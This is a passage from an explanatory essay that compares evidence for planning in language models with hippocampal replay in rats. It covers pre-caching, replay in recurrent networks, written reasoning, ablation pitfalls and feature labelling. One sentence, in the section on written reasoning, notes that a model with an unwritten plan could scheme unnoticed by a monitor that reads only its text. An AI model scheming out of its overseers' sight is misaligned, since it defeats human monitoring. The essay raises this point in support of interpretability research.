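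Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why a model's calculations at one token contain information that helps it predict later ones. One possibility is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is useless for the next word but will help later. The other is breadcrumbs, in which whatever helps with the next word happens to help with later ones too. Training can produce pre-caching because an error at a later token normally also adjusts the calculations at earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked this adjustment to earlier tokens, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models became.

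The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers and has to repeat the latest one, except at certain steps, where it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. The sum is hard to compute all at once but easy if the network has already computed each sine as the number came in. Even when only 1% of steps required the sum, the scaled error was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to prepare for a calculation that is rarely required.

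The result was different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and measured the error per token. An error of 3.28 means the model gave the correct token a probability of e^−3.28, or 3.8%, on average (geometric mean).

| Training | Error per token | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
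| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| No access to activations at earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of access to earlier text, so most of the information these models carried forward was a by-product of predicting the next word. The gap between the myopic and ordinary models grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

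*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a larger gap. Very small models trained on children's stories had errors of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. But pre-caching includes much that is not planning, because many useful calculations need an intermediate step. To learn what usually follows the word "A", for example, a model can first mark every token that comes just after an "A". This mark describes the past, but myopic training gives the model no reason to learn it because it may not help with the next prediction.

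Rofin and colleagues also examined the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They ranked its features by how much each affected later predictions relative to the next one, then trained a decoder to predict words up to five tokens ahead. The decoder relied less on the features that mainly affected later predictions, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This result applies to ordinary text, however, and a model that seldom plans could still plan when it writes a couplet. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a difference between tasks. The computation before each output mainly carried information about the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but carried more about later steps in models trained to find paths.

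On its own, a successful probe on a language model is therefore weak evidence of planning. The rhyme study of Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this objection because inserting a planned word also changed the words before it. The rat also differs less from a language model than it seems to, since the hippocampus may itself learn by predicting what comes next.

### Replay in networks that only track position

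Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track a simulated animal's position from its velocity. The networks had to produce the matching place-cell activity despite random noise in their units. The task involved no goals, rewards or choices. When the trained networks ran without input, their activity wandered smoothly from one represented position to another, much like replay in a resting rat.

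The noise explains why. It keeps pushing the activity towards patterns that do not correspond to any position, so a network that tracks position well has to learn to correct for it. With the input gone, only the correction and the noise remain:

Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + √2 σ η

Here r is the network's activity, p(r) is how common that activity was during tracking, σ is the strength of the noise, and η is a random push. The first term moves the activity towards patterns that were common during tracking, which keeps it on the map, while the noise moves it around. The √2 appears because Krishna and colleagues doubled the variance of the noise at rest. In theory, the network then visits each pattern as often as it did while tracking. If the noise stayed at its waking level, a pattern that had been twice as common as another would appear four times as often. In simulations, resting activity matched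 tracking activity well with or without the extra noise. When the simulated animal had kept to a ring in the middle of its arena, the resting activity mostly kept to the ring too.

This replay resembles the random walks that Stella and colleagues found in sleeping rats, but it lacks the speed and direction of most waking replay. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) added fatigue and momentum. Fatigue, which makes units respond less the longer they are active, drove the activity into more parts of the map but slowed it down. Momentum, which keeps the activity moving in the same direction, sped it up. With both, replay ranged widely and ran faster, but it still had no goal. The theory assumes that the distribution of positions stays the same over time. An earlier paper by the same researchers,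 *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026), showed that this assumption fails for a trip from a start to a destination.

Replay does not appear in every network with place-like cells. *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* reports that these cells emerged from every form of predictive training tested, but replay emerged only in recurrent networks that used head direction to predict several steps of observations. Replay also does not have to be spatial. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* describes a network that spontaneously reactivates past stimuli about as often as it received them.

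Neural sequences can be useful even if they arise as a by-product. Ehsani and Cheng (2026), in *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection*, simulated place cells connected to a ring of cells that set the direction of travel. Noise produced all of the model's sequences, and the model's earlier learning determined which paths they traced. If the model has learned to reach a goal by going north and then east, activity runs ahead along the path as it sets off and switches on the "east" cells while the "north" cells are still active. The ring averages the two directions, so the simulated animal heads north-east and cuts the corner. Learning then strengthens this shorter route.

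In this model, a representation of places ahead changes the next move, which is part of what planning requires. But the model averages actions it has already learned and does not compare outcomes. It has a reflex at the outer walls, but nothing in the averaging would stop the animal from heading into an obstacle across the corner.

Replay-like sequences alone are therefore not evidence of planning, in a network or in a rat. The by-product account implies that replay should favour the places where the animal has spent the most time, but Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the Home well more than other wells where they had spent longer.

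### Experience replay

Programs that learn by trial and error often use experience replay. The program records each step it takes (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation), then later learns again from steps drawn from that record. Krishna and colleagues note that this helps when new experience is scarce or hard to collect, and that similar methods keep a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one.

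The name comes from an analogy with the brain, but the mechanism differs. The program usually stores its records outside the network, while the hippocampus generates replay in the same circuit that is active during behaviour. Each record is also an exact copy of one step, whereas hippocampal replay can join places in an order the rat has never followed.

Programs use experience replay only during training. Once training is over, the developers can delete the stored experiences and the program will choose actions exactly as before. Many programs trained this way look up a stored value for each action, so they are model-free in the strict sense. A network that "uses replay" may therefore never plan at all.

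The analogy does fit Mattar and Daw's proposal that hippocampal replay updates the values an animal will use later. On that account, replay does much the same job as experience replay. The similarity supports the value-learning account but provides little evidence about what happens when an animal pauses at a junction.

### Pauses and written reasoning

A rat's hippocampus stays active while the rat rests, and replay is part of that activity. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token and computes nothing between requests, so the absence of replay between requests is uninformative. The Sokoban network is closer to a pausing rat because it can keep updating its activations while the agent stands still.

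Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, much as an imagined path returns as input in the rollout model of Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar. This may make reasoning models seem a better parallel to the brain, and anyone can read their steps without a decoder. But the steps may be no more causal than a decoded sequence, because the model could have computed its answer first and then written steps that lead to it.

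Better answers after written steps do not prove that a model relies on what the steps say, because the extra tokens also give it more computation. Some models can benefit from filler tokens, meaningless marks in place of reasoning. Wu and colleagues found signs that pre-caching makes this benefit possible in multiplication.

A researcher could test the model's written steps the way experimenters test a rat by moving its food. Suppose a model must choose an arm of a maze described in words, and it writes that the right arm has more food. The researcher changes that sentence to say the right arm is empty and lets the model continue. If it now chooses the left arm, the written outcome affected the choice. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the walls, should have no effect. If the model still chooses the right arm, the choice may have been fixed before the sentence was written,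 or it may depend on the original description rather than the false step. Asking for the answer before the model writes anything would help distinguish these two explanations.

A model's written steps can also leave out its plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model with an unwritten plan could scheme unnoticed by a monitor that reads only its text.

### What removing a part can and cannot show

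If removing part of a network makes the network fail at only one task, that suggests the part is specialised for that task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this reasoning on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

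| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| None of the games starts | 1,560 |
| One or two of the games fail | 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that a game may or may not need in order to start. Jonas and Kording add that removing transistors would be more informative if the experimenter could make the processor repeat a single operation.

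The same mistake is possible with planning. If removing some units stops a network from solving new puzzles but leaves a fixed routine intact, the units may contain the plan, or they may do arithmetic that only the puzzles need. Changing the plan that the units seem to contain, instead of removing them, distinguishes these two explanations. Removing a transistor can prevent a game from starting, but it will not make the player climb a different ladder. Writing a different route into the Sokoban network made the agent follow that route.

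Removing a part can also hide what it does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so might encourage other units to act as backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads in several models, though the repair was partial and varied from head to head.

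When removing part of a network lowers the score of the right answer by less than that part contributed, the explanation may be simpler than a backup switching on. Suppose one part adds 10 to the score, and a later part always subtracts 30% of whatever the first part adds, leaving a total of 7. If a researcher removes the first part, the later part has nothing left to subtract and the total falls to 0. The loss is 7, so the researcher underestimates the first part's contribution of 10, even though no backup has switched on.

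Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for this explanation in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. They weakened the main signal by degrees instead of removing it. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. Instead, the contribution E of a typical later component followed a straight line:

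E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal (1 when intact, 0 when removed, −1 when reversed), "own" is what the component contributes without that signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. γ was clearly different from zero in 68 of 81 components. It was negative in 52 of these, so they opposed the signal even in the intact model, and positive in the other 16, which reinforced it. The models made only one kind of judgement, and nobody has yet shown that the parts of a network that plan behave the same way.

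A rat can compensate by learning a new method over days, or by falling back on an old one, as Packard and McGaugh's rats did. A trained network's weights stay fixed during a test, so it can compensate only through connections it already has.

### Place fields and feature labels

A decoder assigns a burst of firing to the right arm of a maze using a record of where the rat was when those cells fired before. By contrast, a researcher who says a feature in a language model stands for "rabbit" usually relies on reading examples. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, looked at the texts that activated a feature most and at the words it made more or less likely, then labelled it by hand. For larger tests, they counted an active feature as representing the planned word if it directly promoted that word or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The other five texts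 could be about something else, and the rule doesn't account for texts that activate the feature weakly.

Even an accurate label may not reveal what a feature does. Ahmad and colleagues identified components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. Some had no effect on the model's verdicts, and others pushed the model away from the correct one.

The difference from place fields is real but depends on the network. Probes for chess and Sokoban are trained on board squares and the moves the program made, which are as objective as a rat's position. Place fields also have a weakness, since they may differ between running and a ripple. Interventions can test either kind of label. When researchers activated the feature they had labelled "green", the model ended its line with "green", as expected from the label, a result that the examples alone could not guarantee.

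### Why networks should meet a stricter standard

Networks are also easier to study than brains in some ways. Researchers have access to every activation, and they can rerun a network with the same input and random numbers while changing one thing, so any difference in the output comes from that change. An experimenter working with a rat has to compare averages over trials in which the rat's attention, hunger and memory also varied.

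Researchers cannot repeat a rat's development, but they can sometimes rerun a network's entire training. Rofin and colleagues trained small models twice from the same random starting weights, with the data in the same order, so that the second run repeated the first. During the second run, they measured what each training step contributed to features they had found at the end of the first.

Evidence that would be impressive in a rat should therefore count for less in a network. A correlation between hippocampal activity and a rat's next turn is worth publishing because better evidence is hard to get. A probe that predicts a network's next move is only a reason to run the intervention. That may take an afternoon, and it may show, as it did for Ma and Rui, that most models do not use what the probe found. It is also reasonable to expect researchers to include inputs on which the network fails,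 to vary the strength of a change as Ahmad and colleagues did, and to try the same change on an unrelated task.

Running one network a thousand times is like running a thousand trials with one rat, so a general claim needs several networks trained separately. Access to a network's internals also does not guarantee an understanding of how it works. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of their processor and about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of simulated activity. Standard neuroscience methods found structure in the data but did not recover how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

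### Two invalid inferences

A network without replay may still be able to plan, because replay is only one way to represent future states. The spacetime attractor, for example, settles on a whole path at once, without running through it. Hanna and Ameisen's largest model has no resting activity in which replay could occur, yet it represented "accountant" before writing "an". It looked only one word ahead, but this shows that foresight does not need a replayed sequence.

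The other inference, that a network that plans must have experiences, does not follow from the definition of planning, which does not mention feeling. A satellite navigation program fits the definition because it compares predicted journey times before it picks a route, yet hardly anyone takes this as a sign that the program feels anything. Planning in a network would be relevant evidence if imagining the future were part of what makes a creature conscious, as some theories might hold, but none of these experiments tests that idea, so it would need support from elsewhere. The exchange between Corballis and Suddendorf showed that even in the rat, a decoded path leaves open whether the animal imagines a future of its own. A lack of planning does not rule out experience either, since an animal acting purely from habit might still feel hungry.
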